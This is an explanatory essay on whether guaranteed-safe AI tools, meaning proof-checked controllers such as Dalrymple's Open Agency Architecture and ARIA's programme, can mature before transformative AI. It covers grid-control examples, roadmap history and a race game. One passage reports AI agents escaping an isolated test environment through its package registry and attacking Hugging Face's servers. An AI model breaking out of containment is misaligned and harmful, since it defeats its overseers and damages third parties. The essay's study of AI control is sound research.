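# Whether guaranteed-safe AI tools can mature before transformative general AI

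## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and what would count as ready in time?

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to building AI in which developers deploy a system only with a checkable proof that it meets a safety specification, relative to a formal model of its environment. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by seventeen researchers, including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple had sketched an earlier version in 2022 as the Open Agency Architecture. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, lists three parts that these methods share: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

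Much of the debate about guaranteed-safe AI is about whether it can work at all. A separate question is whether it can work soon enough, since general AI is advancing while researchers build the tools. Answering that requires knowing roughly what the tools are.

### The three parts on an electricity grid

Great Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and this frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. If a large power station fails, the inertia of heavy rotors still spinning elsewhere briefly slows the fall, and batteries and other fast reserves then have to replace the missing power. On 9 August 2019, a frequency event affected more than a million customers, according to the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) from Ofgem, the energy regulator. Suppose an AI controller decides how much reserve to hold and when to release it. Grid balancing is one of the areas in which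 ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, may demonstrate its own version of guaranteed-safe AI.

The world model is a mathematical description of the grid, including what is uncertain about it. One line of physics sits at its core:

$$\text{rate of fall (Hz/s)} = \frac{50 \times \text{power lost (GW)}}{2 \times \text{inertia (GVA.s)}}$$

Inertia is measured in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s), a unit of the energy stored in the rotors. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, plans for a largest single loss of 1,800 megawatts. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) puts the inertia needed to keep the frequency from falling faster than 0.5 hertz per second at 90 GVA.s, and the formula gives the same result: 50 × 1.8 / (2 × 90) = 0.5. Losing the unit also removes about 12 GVA.s of inertia, so NESO proposed a minimum of 102 GVA.s before the failure.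 At that rate of fall, and with no reserves, the frequency would drop below 49.2 hertz in 1.6 seconds. The rest of the model is messier because it has to cover how often stations fail, how often two fail together and how quickly batteries respond.

The specification is a precise statement of what the controller must or must not do. NESO's policy already contains a suitable clause, which requires the frequency to stay between 49.2 and 50.5 hertz after the loss of any single large unit. For rarer combinations of failures NESO accepts some risk, and it calculates that under its proposed policy the frequency would fall to 49.2 hertz once in 23 years and to 48.8 hertz once in 30. A specification could turn the 23-year figure into a limit by requiring that the probability of a fall to 49.2 hertz in any year not exceed 1 in 23, or a little over 4 per cent. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the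 thesis behind ARIA's programme of that name, gives the general form, which is that if condition A holds of the system at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a stated range.

The verifier takes a proof that this controller meets this specification in this model, and accepts or rejects it.

### How a proof covers cases that tests miss

A finite proof can cover infinitely many situations because it does not check them one by one. The usual method, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains, is to find an invariant, which is a property that holds in every starting state, survives every step and rules out a violation. On the grid, the property might be that the remaining reserve can stop the frequency from falling to 49.2 hertz after any failure the model allows next. The prover shows that this is true when the controller starts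 and then, which is harder, that no failure, change in demand or action by the controller can make it false. If both hold, the frequency never reaches 49.2 hertz in the model, however long the controller runs.

Bounding a probability requires a slightly different mathematical object. Dalrymple lists several, including barrier certificates and supermartingales. One simple version assigns every state of the model a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the frequency is at or below 49.2 hertz. If, from every state, the controller keeps the expected score at the next step no higher than the current score, the probability of ever reaching 49.2 hertz is at most the starting score. A grid that begins the year with a score of 0.04 therefore has at most a 4 per cent chance of such a fall, just inside the 1-in-23 ceiling.

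Tests provide a different kind of evidence. In an evaluation, testers give an AI model a finite set of prompts and use a sample of its answers to estimate how often it behaves unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Dalrymple argues that both methods can reveal faults, but a clean result is little evidence of how the model will behave on prompts nobody tried or once users build it into larger programs.

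Kang and Kim explain the difference in terms of logic. One example proves that a system can fail, but proving that it cannot fail requires covering every input and every length of run, which no list of passed tests does. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all, but a memory of *n* bits has up to 2^*n* of them. They illustrate the problem with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and attacked Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that the tests had missed.

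The contrast is less stark for the grid. Power stations mostly fail by accident, and 3,000 simulated years without a bad fall would be decent evidence that the yearly risk is below about one in a thousand, if the simulated years resemble real ones. A proof would also cover rare combinations of events that the simulation missed, but it would rest on a model of the same grid, with many of the same assumptions. The case for proof is much stronger when something is searching for the failures that simulation missed, whether a human attacker or a capable AI pursuing its task by any available route.

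### Why an untrusted AI may search for the proof

Finding a danger score that works for a national grid could be extremely hard, but confirming that a given score works is far more mechanical when the full argument comes with it. A proof certificate is evidence complete enough for a small trusted program to confirm the result. This is why Dalrymple wants "black-box" AI systems to do the searching. It does not matter whether the AI is honest or how it found its answer, because a bad proof fails the check.

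Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, already works this way. Its kernel, a small program, checks proofs from any source. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. De Moura adds that people had not expected this to be possible yet.

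The kernel can be wrong, though. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed five faults that could lead it to accept a proof of a false statement. The one described in Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) was found with the help of an OpenAI model and did not affect the recommended way of checking possibly dishonest proofs. Six days later, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed a fault that did. The independent checker nanoda did not have that fault, but the researcher Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. OpenAI then used internal models to find three more faults in the kernel, which Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed.

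Those last three matter only for deliberately constructed input from an untrusted source, but the proofs in guaranteed-safe AI would come from such a source. Using several independent checkers helps, because an attacker then needs a flaw in each. AI-assisted attacks have also led to fixes for some of the flaws. Still, keeping a checker trustworthy takes continuing work.

### What the guarantee leaves to human judgement

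According to Kang and Kim, four risks remain after a system is proven safe. The proof checker may be faulty. The mathematical theory behind the proof may be inconsistent, though this is the least worrying of the four, because every other proof in the theory shares the risk and logicians have studied it for a century. The definitions may fail to capture what people mean by safety. The deployed system may be able to do things that the model used in the proof cannot.

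NESO's figures show how much a risk estimate can depend on the model. In 2024 it estimated that grid frequency would fall to 49.2 hertz once in 29 years. In 2025 it changed the estimate to once in 23 years, mainly because it had reviewed how often failures coincide. A certificate for the older figure would still have been mathematically valid, but for a model that NESO no longer accepted.

Ofgem withheld approval of the 2025 proposals that December, chiefly because NESO had given too little detail about its assumptions. An independent review had found the general approach sound, but Ofgem's summary of that review, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, notes a lack of detailed validation and a simplified model of frequency. Industry companies had also asked about regional differences in inertia and a type of electrical oscillation, which NESO said were outside the report's immediate scope.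 A proof built on NESO's model would not cover them either. These gaps are not an argument against using proofs, because the operator relies on the model with or without one. But the guarantee would be only as reliable as the modelling and validation behind it, which a proof checker cannot do.

Dalrymple says teams of humans must audit the world model, so it has to be written in a language they can read. The audit must continue after launch. Researchers at the University of York, writing about self-driving systems, argue that a deployed system must keep checking whether the assumptions behind its safety case still hold.

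ARIA calls the whole workflow the gatekeeper. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, other copies search for proofs, and a training process produces a controller that is easy to verify. The controller goes into service only after the checker accepts its certificate. Monitors then compare incoming data with the world model, and a more cautious backup controller takes over if verification fails. ARIA has since changed how it plans to develop this workflow. ARIA (2025) describes dropping the selection of a team for the machine-learning part and widening the toolkit to software and hardware.

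### Two dates, and several versions of each

Whether the tools are "ready in time" depends on when they are ready and when the world needs them, and both dates are ambiguous. Readiness can mean at least four things, and Dalrymple's thesis contains a goal matching each.

| Level of readiness | What has to exist | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | A trained controller with proved safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | The controller balances a simulated grid and has a valid certificate |
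| Tool for non-specialists | Software with which experts who are not mathematicians can write and revise models and specifications | NESO's engineers update the model themselves when new batteries connect |
| Production deployment | An organisation that relies on a certified system in its daily work | The controller manages real reserves |
| Global coverage | Enough certified systems, in enough places, to bring the risk from rogue AI down to an acceptable level | Certified control is routine on grids in many countries, and in other critical systems |

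Either the demonstration or the tool could come first. Production deployment takes longer than either would suggest, because it depends on institutions. In June 2023 Ofgem approved cutting the grid's minimum inertia, a single number in an existing policy, from 140 to 120 GVA.s. NESO completed the cut a year later, after unexpected oscillations delayed the start. NESO submitted a further cut to 102 GVA.s in May 2025, sent Ofgem a supplementary report on 31 March 2026, and was then waiting for a decision again, according to its *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)* page. An AI controller with a novel kind of certificate would presumably face more questions.

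Global coverage is a separate goal, because a perfectly verified grid controller in Britain does not stop a company elsewhere from building a dangerous AI. Coverage means either that the developers of the most powerful systems hold them to the same standard, or that certified systems defend the world well enough against developers who refuse.

There are three possible deadlines. The first is AI that automates AI research by doing the work of the laboratories' own research staff. Progress may speed up sharply after that, so a plan that assumed ten more years might have only two. The second is transformative general AI, which could do most intellectual work and would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. By then, grid operators and everyone else will be under strong pressure to hand decisions to whichever system performs best, even if it isn't certified. The third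 is superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Human auditors might no longer be able to follow the world models it wrote, and it might find flaws in checkers that nobody else could. The three will probably arrive in this order, but the gaps between them could be months or decades.

Two people could agree on every date and still disagree about whether the tools mature in time, depending on which milestones they compare. Suppose, with invented dates, that the demonstration comes in 2028, production deployment in 2031 and global coverage in 2040, while AI research is automated in 2029, most intellectual work is automated in 2032 and superintelligence arrives in 2035. The demonstration then comes before all three AI milestones, production deployment comes after the automation of research but before the other two, and global coverage comes after all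 three.

Which pair to use depends on what the tools are for. If the aim is to persuade governments and companies that a safer route exists, a demonstration before AI research is automated may be enough, because they could still change course. If the aim is to run power grids safely with AI, the tools need to be deployed in production by the time AI does most intellectual work. Dalrymple has a larger aim, which is to end the acute risk period, when newly built AI could cause a global catastrophe and no adequate defence exists, while using superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. That requires global coverage before anyone runs a superintelligence outside such systems, which is much harder to achieve. This deadline is also the least fixed, since developers could push it back by agreeing to wait. Dalrymple expects their willingness to wait to depend on how many years the safe route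 takes and how much money it makes along the way.

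## What schedule did the Open Agency Architecture set itself?

Dalrymple proposed the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) on 20 December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong as davidad. He asked what kind of AI system could end the acute risk period without creating worse risks of its own, and he split the work into three jobs. AI systems would help people write down a model of how the world works and what they want from it, a planning system would look for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well in that model, and other systems would act in real time.

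The post, a short early draft, lists four hypotheses, and Dalrymple thought the plan would work if all four were true. Each describes something that had to become possible before less careful developers built general AI, so together they amount to a rough schedule, though the post gives no dates.

### Four things that had to become possible

In the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, Dalrymple supposed that people could train a world model that captures enough of the world's workings to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans could fully understand it, as scientists understand existing science. The model would be "infra-Bayesian", which roughly means that it would hold a set of probability estimates instead of the single estimate in an ordinary model, and a proof would have to work for the worst of them. For example, NESO's revised risk estimate depends on an assumption about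 how often failures coincide. An infra-Bayesian model of the grid would use a range for that frequency, and a certificate would have to hold at the bad end of the range.

Under the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which is about the specification, there are features of the future that humans can understand and that can feasibly be kept near zero, and keeping all of them there would make human survival very likely. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explainer by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, includes his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Most of the features would measure violations of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and everything outside it. That would cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which grows inside the boundary. Dalrymple accepted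 this because he wanted to prevent catastrophes without first formalising all of human values.

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is about verification, and it is the only hypothesis with a deadline. Developers would train a policy so that a verified program could establish reliable bounds on the policy's behaviour in the world model. Highly capable AI would speed up the checking but could not affect whether the result was correct. All this had to become feasible "soon enough" that everyone needed to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it. The deadline is therefore the point at which some necessary laboratory or government would rather keep racing, and it moves with the pace of AI and with how much those parties fear an accident.

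In 2023 the evidence on this hypothesis was mixed. Kolly and Segerie reported that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. For AI agents trained by trial and error, which the OAA would use, model checking worked only in simple environments, and they were unsure whether it could scale within a few years.

The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that trainers can give an AI a time limit, so that even a very capable system does not entrench itself. One method is a reward that turns negative if the system has not wound down by a set time, although this does not let its owners shut it down whenever they want. Dalrymple was fairly confident about the thesis but less clear about how long the limit should be. In the 2022 post he suggested that the founding coalition might let the top-level system run for decades while others solved a more ambitious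 form of alignment. Kolly and Segerie use a week as their example and describe him as optimistic about safety rules that would hold for a few weeks. They thought that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. If they are right, the OAA would have provided much less time than the original post implied.

In the discussion under his post, Dalrymple wrote that he would prefer people to trust AIs as something like virtuous moral agents, but feared that nobody would work out how before general AI arrived. He called the OAA a compromise, made because timelines were short and theoretical progress on the better option was insufficient.

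He also argued that if any hypothesis failed, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That seems fair about harm from the plan itself, but a failure discovered in 2029 would leave much less time to try another approach than one discovered in 2023.

In a mid-2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple recalled having said that the whole plan would take five to ten years, which means 2027 to 2032. He also recalled that the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy had thought 30 to 60 years more likely. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* similarly put the timeline "closer to 60 years than 6". A recollection nearly four years later is weak evidence of what Dalrymple expected at the time, but the five-to-ten-year range fits the dated roadmap he helped write.

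### The roadmap of April 2023

That roadmap is in an annex to the explainer, and Dalrymple wrote much of the annex. The roadmap assumes everything happens as fast as possible, so its target dates are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

| Stage | Target date | Latest date | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | None given | Academic groundwork and proof-of-concept experiments |
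| First industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | None given | AI companies take an interest and start projects inside their laboratories |
| Laboratory commitments | Late 2024 or 2025 | 2028 | A formal arrangement under which the laboratories collectively invest more in the OAA |
| International consortium | Planning starts in 2024 | 2029 | An international body forms to build the OAA |

The early research consisted of small projects, several suitable for interns. Mathematicians would develop a "meta-ontology", a common framework for combining the kinds of equation that different sciences use. Programmers would build a toy world that the annex calls an infra-Bayesian "Super Mario", then apply the same methods to smart electricity grids. Others would train language models to write in PRISM, an existing language for probabilistic models.

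The most concrete project was to use a language model to guide model-checking software, which currently depends on hand-written rules of thumb. Researchers would first have an existing checker record what those rules produce at each step on a wide range of benchmark problems. They would then fine-tune a language model to imitate the rules, replace the rules with it, and train it further by rewarding it for solving problems, with larger rewards for faster solutions. The roadmap made both the early research and the industry projects conditional on this succeeding.

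The annex calls laboratory commitments "the critical thing". Preparing for them is largely a matter of building a reputation. Supporters would need credibility inside the laboratories, introductions to chief executives, a clear request and a public position paper with "legendary names" on it. They would also need a detailed method for bargaining between the parties. The consortium's 2029 date is also political in origin, since Dalrymple thought anything later would feel like a slowdown to people who want AI to advance quickly.

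The roadmap's last date is for forming the consortium. It gives no dates for finishing the world model, checking a policy against it or deploying anything. If 2032 was the outer limit of Dalrymple's range, a consortium formed in 2029 would have had about three years to complete what Kolly and Segerie thought would be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in human history.

Kolly and Segerie also expected the plan to need AI that was already dangerous, because writing the world model would require language models close to general AI. They placed that level of ability above the ability to publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which they took as the threshold for AI that improves itself. On that view, nobody could build the world model until AI had begun to automate AI research, and only an agreement among the developers could then allow enough time to build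 it. They thought the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. This explains why half the stages are about commitments rather than mathematics. OAA could therefore have missed its deadline even if the technical work had been perfect.

### Would it cost less than the Large Hadron Collider?

Dalrymple agreed that the project would be one of humanity's most significant scientific efforts, yet he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The estimate depends on AI doing most of the writing. AI would go through about 2 million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information, and turn the findings into formal models that humans would check line by line. The models would not need to cover physics deeper than quantum chemistry, because an AI that had passed the check would avoid risky physics experiments. Kolly and Segerie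 cited Microsoft Flight Simulator as an example of what people can already model. They thought the OAA's world model would be only a bit more difficult than having AI write a game like that.

Commenters on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* challenged the estimate in two ways. One, who had years of experience simulating quantum chemistry, objected to the idea that the model "only" had to reach the level of quantum chemistry. The commenter said that calculating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre across could take days on hundreds of processor cores, and that researchers could not reliably predict from simulations whether a material would be a superconductor.

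Another commenter asked about a much more modest guarantee, that a screen truthfully shows which program a computer is running. An AI could tamper with the screen through an undiscovered security flaw. Ruling that out seems to require verifying all of the machine's hardware and software, and if verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, that expense alone could exceed the budget. Someone replied that the checker could reject any action unless the model shows that it is very unlikely to exploit a flaw, which would not require finding the flaws. The questioner agreed that this looked easier, but doubted that any method in sight could do it and still let the AI do useful work.

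Dalrymple has since responded to the chemistry objection. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a world model is a body of scientific assumptions rather than a simulator that plays out the future. An AI can use those assumptions to prove, for example, that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. This helps because a proof can often use a coarse bound where a simulation would need to model every atom. It helps less with the 2022 design, which included a "verified simulator" that had to run fast enough to supply worst-case scenarios while the policy was in training.

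In the same interview he said that auditing the model could take "many thousands or hundreds of thousands" of scientists, with AI assistance. If each auditor cost $100,000 a year, 5,000 would cost $500 million a year and 200,000 would cost $20 billion. The collider cost several billion dollars to build, so the comparison is plausible at the low end of his range but looks wrong at the high end.

The plan might have run short of experts before it ran short of money. According to Kolly and Segerie, Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood her series of posts on it. Yet experts from many sciences would have had to check work written in that framework. Easier software could hide some of the mathematics from them, and Kolly and Segerie mention the modelling tool AlgebraicJulia as an attempt at this. But as far as they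 knew, nobody had ever run an infra-Bayesian simulation of any size.

### A smaller version for budgets and committees

On 10 May 2023, three weeks after the explainer, the AI Objectives Institute set out a more modest path in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*. Dalrymple and Segerie wrote it with Deger Turan and Tantum Collins. They observed that institutions already do much of what the OAA would do, since they list options, predict consequences, weigh people's preferences and choose. A prototype could therefore help real organisations make decisions, and improve as they used it, without waiting for near-general AI.

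They broke the work into nine projects, and one of their examples was participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. Let $X$ be the set of proposals and $b$ the total budget. An option is then a function $f$ that gives each proposal $i$ a non-negative amount of money, subject to

$$\sum_{i \in X} f(i) \le b$$

A language model would translate a plain description of the decision into this form. The simplest world model would be a council of experts who write down what they think each choice would lead to. Residents would name the features they care about and give each a weight. One such feature might be fairness, measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. A program would then choose the allocation by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they could expect without an agreement. In the version Dalrymple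 had coded for two people, one of them, chosen at random, would decide alone if they failed to agree.

This is a sensible way to get something working, but it mostly tests the easier half of the OAA. The roadmap excluded model checking, simulation and time-bounded training. One of its nine projects came close to verification. It would have taken an algorithm for training verified controllers, designed for problems such as balancing a pendulum and avoiding collisions, and tried it on periodic decisions about research funding. But a successful budgeting tool would have given little evidence about whether anyone could verify a powerful policy soon enough. The roadmap also had no dates, so its progress could not be measured against a schedule.

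### How the roadmap turned out

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie revisited the plan in the winter of 2024–25, as part of LessWrong's yearly review of older posts. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) places the explainer among the top fifty of the 6,264 posts from 2023. Segerie's verdict on the plan was more mixed, amounting to yes on the non-technical side and no on the technical side.

Coalition-building had gone much better than Segerie expected. ARIA had appointed Dalrymple as a programme director with about $74 million over four years, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had come out with famous co-authors, and Yoshua Bengio had become the programme's scientific director. Segerie therefore judged that the laboratory commitments were almost in place, roughly on the target date, and thought ARIA had made the separate industry projects unnecessary.

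That score is too generous, because the roadmap called for a formal arrangement in which the AI laboratories themselves would invest more in the OAA. Supporters needed a position paper, among other things, before they could ask for that arrangement, and public money from one country is not a commitment by the companies building general AI. Dalrymple had gathered impressive means of persuasion, but the laboratories had not agreed to anything.

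The early research, due in the third quarter of 2023, was unfinished more than a year later. Segerie found that a large team of mathematicians was working on the meta-ontology, perhaps the most important item. Language models could already more or less write PRISM, and Segerie expected general AI progress to make them good enough at it without special effort. There was no language model guiding a model checker, no infra-Bayesian Super Mario and no smart grid. International coordination was also a bigger bottleneck than Segerie had thought, though the same was true for rival plans. Segerie still considered this the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, but concluded that it would probably not happen in time.

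Segerie did not recommend "safe by design" approaches to policymakers, mainly because of the missing prototypes. Segerie argued that someone should have built a toy version within two years if it was simple, and that people needed to know if it was hard.

A second reviewer, sceptical of the plan from the start, wanted prototypes for a different reason. Most of the technical work so far had gone into mathematical foundations, and the reviewer thought it made more sense to build minimal prototypes that tested the main points of disagreement. The reviewer expected them to fail and thought it better that they fail early. If Dalrymple expected them to work, he had just as much reason to build them, because a success would surprise many people. The reviewer's test case was a robot factory. The reviewer found it quite implausible that the OAA could deliver a provably safe one, yet thought useful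 AI would have to achieve at least that. The reviewer also found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider, and doubted that governments and companies would accept the burden of the safe route even if everything else worked.

The case for early prototypes is convincing whichever side is right about the OAA, and Dalrymple seems to have accepted a version of it from the beginning. Under the 2022 post, a commenter argued that if the mathematics worked, a much smaller example should work too. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed and said such an example was on his list of things to demonstrate. The roadmap scheduled the toy example and the meta-ontology for the same quarter, so evidently neither was expected to wait for the other. This weakens one defence of the delay, which is that a toy built before the meta-ontology existed might have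 tested the wrong mathematics.

Part of the trouble may be that nobody had defined the toy prototype, an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". One reader, who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year, commented on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that neither the reader nor Kosoy could guess what the phrase meant. Another commenter guessed that it meant running the gatekeeper workflow inside a video game. An ARIA funding call later invited small prototypes of that sort, with Atari games as an example.

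By mid-2026 the programme had still not produced any usable world-modelling tools. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that it had so far funded mostly theory, and that there was nothing yet that anyone could "go and play with". A thesis of several hundred pages on the mathematics of world models was due that September, programmers were starting on an implementation, and he expected useful tools by the end of 2027. He described this as on track, which it may be by ARIA's timetable, but the tools would arrive more than four years after the first proof-of-concept experiments in the 2023 roadmap.

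The consortium's 2029 date has not passed, but Dalrymple no longer expects the international coordination needed to meet it. He also now considers his earlier range of 2027 to 2032 too late for the OAA's original purpose, which was to keep anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He said the method would have had to be ready already to do that.

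## How slow can the safe route be before its strategic case fails?

The 2022 proposal set only a relative deadline. Dalrymple's early 2024 thesis for ARIA's programme specified that the safe route must reduce the risk from rogue AI to an acceptable level in under 15 years, and in the meantime yield more than 5 per cent of the value that unconstrained AI would produce. Dalrymple argued that if a global scientific consensus formed that this was feasible, holding back together could become a stable choice for the main players.

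Such limits come from a two-player game in Appendix B of the thesis. Each player, which could be a state or a company, chooses once between two strategies. "Safe design" means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period ends. "Mainstream" means building superhuman AI without those guarantees.

### What a delay costs

The cost of waiting enters the game through one formula:

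$$\alpha = \alpha_0(1 - \gamma^T) + \gamma^T$$

$T$ is the length of the restricted period in years, and $\alpha_0$ is the share of unconstrained AI's value that the safe systems still produce during it. $\gamma$ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 a year from now. Dalrymple sets it at 1/1.0533, or about 0.95, using the US central bank's interest rate at the time. The result, $\alpha$, is the share of unconstrained AI's total value, over all future years, that players keep if they take the safe route.

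The formula is a weighted average. The first $T$ years account for a fraction $1 - \gamma^T$ of all discounted future value, and players keep only $\alpha_0$ of that. They keep all of the remaining $\gamma^T$, which comes later.

For the situation after a successful programme, Dalrymple uses $T = 10$ years and $\alpha_0$ = 16.9 per cent. Then $\gamma^{10}$ is 0.595, so

$$\alpha = 0.169 \times 0.405 + 0.595 \approx 0.66$$

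Ten years of restraint therefore costs about a third of the total value.

### Why the game is a stag hunt

Dalrymple measures outcomes on a scale where 1 means winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned, and 0 means a catastrophic accident. The parameter $\beta$ is the value of losing to a rival's aligned mainstream AI, which he sets at 0.10. Whoever loses to a safe design gets 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because the builders of a safe design would share the benefits.

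An accident has a probability of 50 per cent with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with a safe design. Two players with the same strategy are equally likely to win, but a player who is safe alone wins only 5 per cent of the time. These numbers give four expected payoffs:

- If both are safe, each gets 0.994 × 0.66, or about 0.66.
- If both race, each gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10), or about 0.28.
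- A player who races against a safe one gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.475, plus 0.03 for the small chance that the safe player wins, or about 0.51.
- A player who is safe alone gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, plus 0.03 for the chance of winning, or about 0.08.

| | The other player is safe | The other player races |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe design** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does better by being safe if the other is safe (0.66 to 0.51) and by racing if the other races (0.28 to 0.08). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the other player did, so mutual restraint would collapse even though both players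 preferred it to mutual racing.

Both players do better in the restrained equilibrium, but they may not reach it. A player who is unsure what the other will do should hold back only if the other is at least 57 per cent likely to hold back too.

### The longest wait that keeps restraint stable

Mutual restraint is stable as long as being safe together pays at least as much as racing against a safe player. Keeping $\alpha$ as an unknown, and including the loser's 1 per cent deduction, the condition is

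$$0.989\alpha \ge 0.475 + 0.049\alpha$$

so $\alpha$ must be at least 0.475/0.940, or about 0.505. The safe route has to preserve just over half the total value. Solving the first formula for $T$ turns this into a time limit:

$$T_{\max} = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{0.505 - \alpha_0}{1 - \alpha_0}\right)}{\ln \gamma}$$

With $\alpha_0$ at 16.9 per cent, the fraction in brackets is 0.405 and the limit is 17.4 years. With $\alpha_0$ at 5 per cent, the fraction is 0.479 and the limit is 14.2 years. The thesis therefore rounds its two conditions. A route that took exactly 15 years would need to yield about 8.6 per cent along the way.

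The early benefits matter less than the schedule. A safe route that produced nothing until it was finished could still take 13 years before its strategic case failed, and raising $\alpha_0$ from zero to 16.9 per cent extends that limit by only about four years.

Well before the limit, however, restraint starts to require a great deal of trust. The table keeps $\alpha_0$ at 16.9 per cent.

| Length of the safe route | Payoff if both are safe | Payoff for racing against a safe player | Confidence needed that the other holds back |
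|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.80 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 10 years | 0.66 | 0.51 | 57% |
| 15 years | 0.54 | 0.50 | 83% |
| 17.4 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 20 years | 0.46 | 0.50 | No level is enough |

Dalrymple also estimated that in 2024 the players themselves expected the safe route to take 30 years and yield 3 per cent. On those figures mutual restraint is worth 0.23, less than mutual racing, so nobody would want an agreement. A successful programme was supposed to change the perceived figures to 13 years and 6 per cent. Those figures barely make the game a stag hunt, and each player would need to be 87 per cent confident of the other's restraint, so an agreement would have been fragile even if the programme had persuaded everyone.

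### How much depends on the assumptions

Dalrymple calls the 50 per cent accident probability "minimally confident" because, with only two possible outcomes, it minimises the largest possible error. It isn't an estimate from evidence. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but a player deciding whether to race would use their own estimate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. Putting 15 per cent into Dalrymple's game cuts the limit from 17.4 years to 3.6. The ten-year example stays a stag hunt only if the accident probability is above about 34 per cent.

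The 0.6 per cent figure for safe designs matters much less. Even raising it to 10 per cent, which would be a weak guarantee, would shorten the limit only to 14.6 years.

Another assumption has the opposite effect and shortens the time limit. It treats a catastrophe as no worse than permanently going without AI's benefits, because an accident has a value of 0, the same as the $\alpha$ of a safe route that took forever and yielded nothing. Most people would consider human extinction far worse. Suppose instead that players think a catastrophe is as much worse than having no advanced AI as winning is better. With a 50 per cent accident risk, any safe route that yields more than about 1 per cent along the way then has no time limit. With a 15 per cent risk, the limit rises from 3.6 years to about 8.

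*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, makes the general point with a simpler game, in which the alternative to racing is not building superintelligence at all. If doom is as bad as winning is good, a pause becomes stable at a 50 per cent risk of doom. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that whether a pause is stable depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, and that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level. Their formula implies that in a winner-takes-all race between exact equals, with little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause is stable only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad for each state as a safe win would be good.

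The limit also depends on players' patience. At the 1 per cent interest rate that Dalrymple uses in a separate chart about the distant future, it rises from 17.4 years to about 91. At 10 per cent, which a private investor might demand, it falls to 9.5 years. So "under 15 years" is best read as the answer for one kind of player, who thinks disaster is as likely as not but isn't especially afraid of it, and who discounts the future at a lender's rate. The finding that speed matters more than early dividends is more robust, at least for safe routes that yield only a small share of AI's value.

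### Can each player see what the other is doing?

In Dalrymple's game, the players choose once, and restraint works only if each expects the other to show restraint too, but nothing in the game accounts for that expectation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, similarly calls the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" because each state would rather cooperate but should race if the other does. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its basic model of the United States and China, the two sides end up sabotaging each other, although adding shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

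Dalrymple wanted guaranteed-safe AI tools to let countries and companies check the certificates of one another's AI systems against internationally agreed norms. But a certificate covers only a system its owner has declared. It can't show that the owner isn't training a second system elsewhere, which is what a nervous rival would most want to know.

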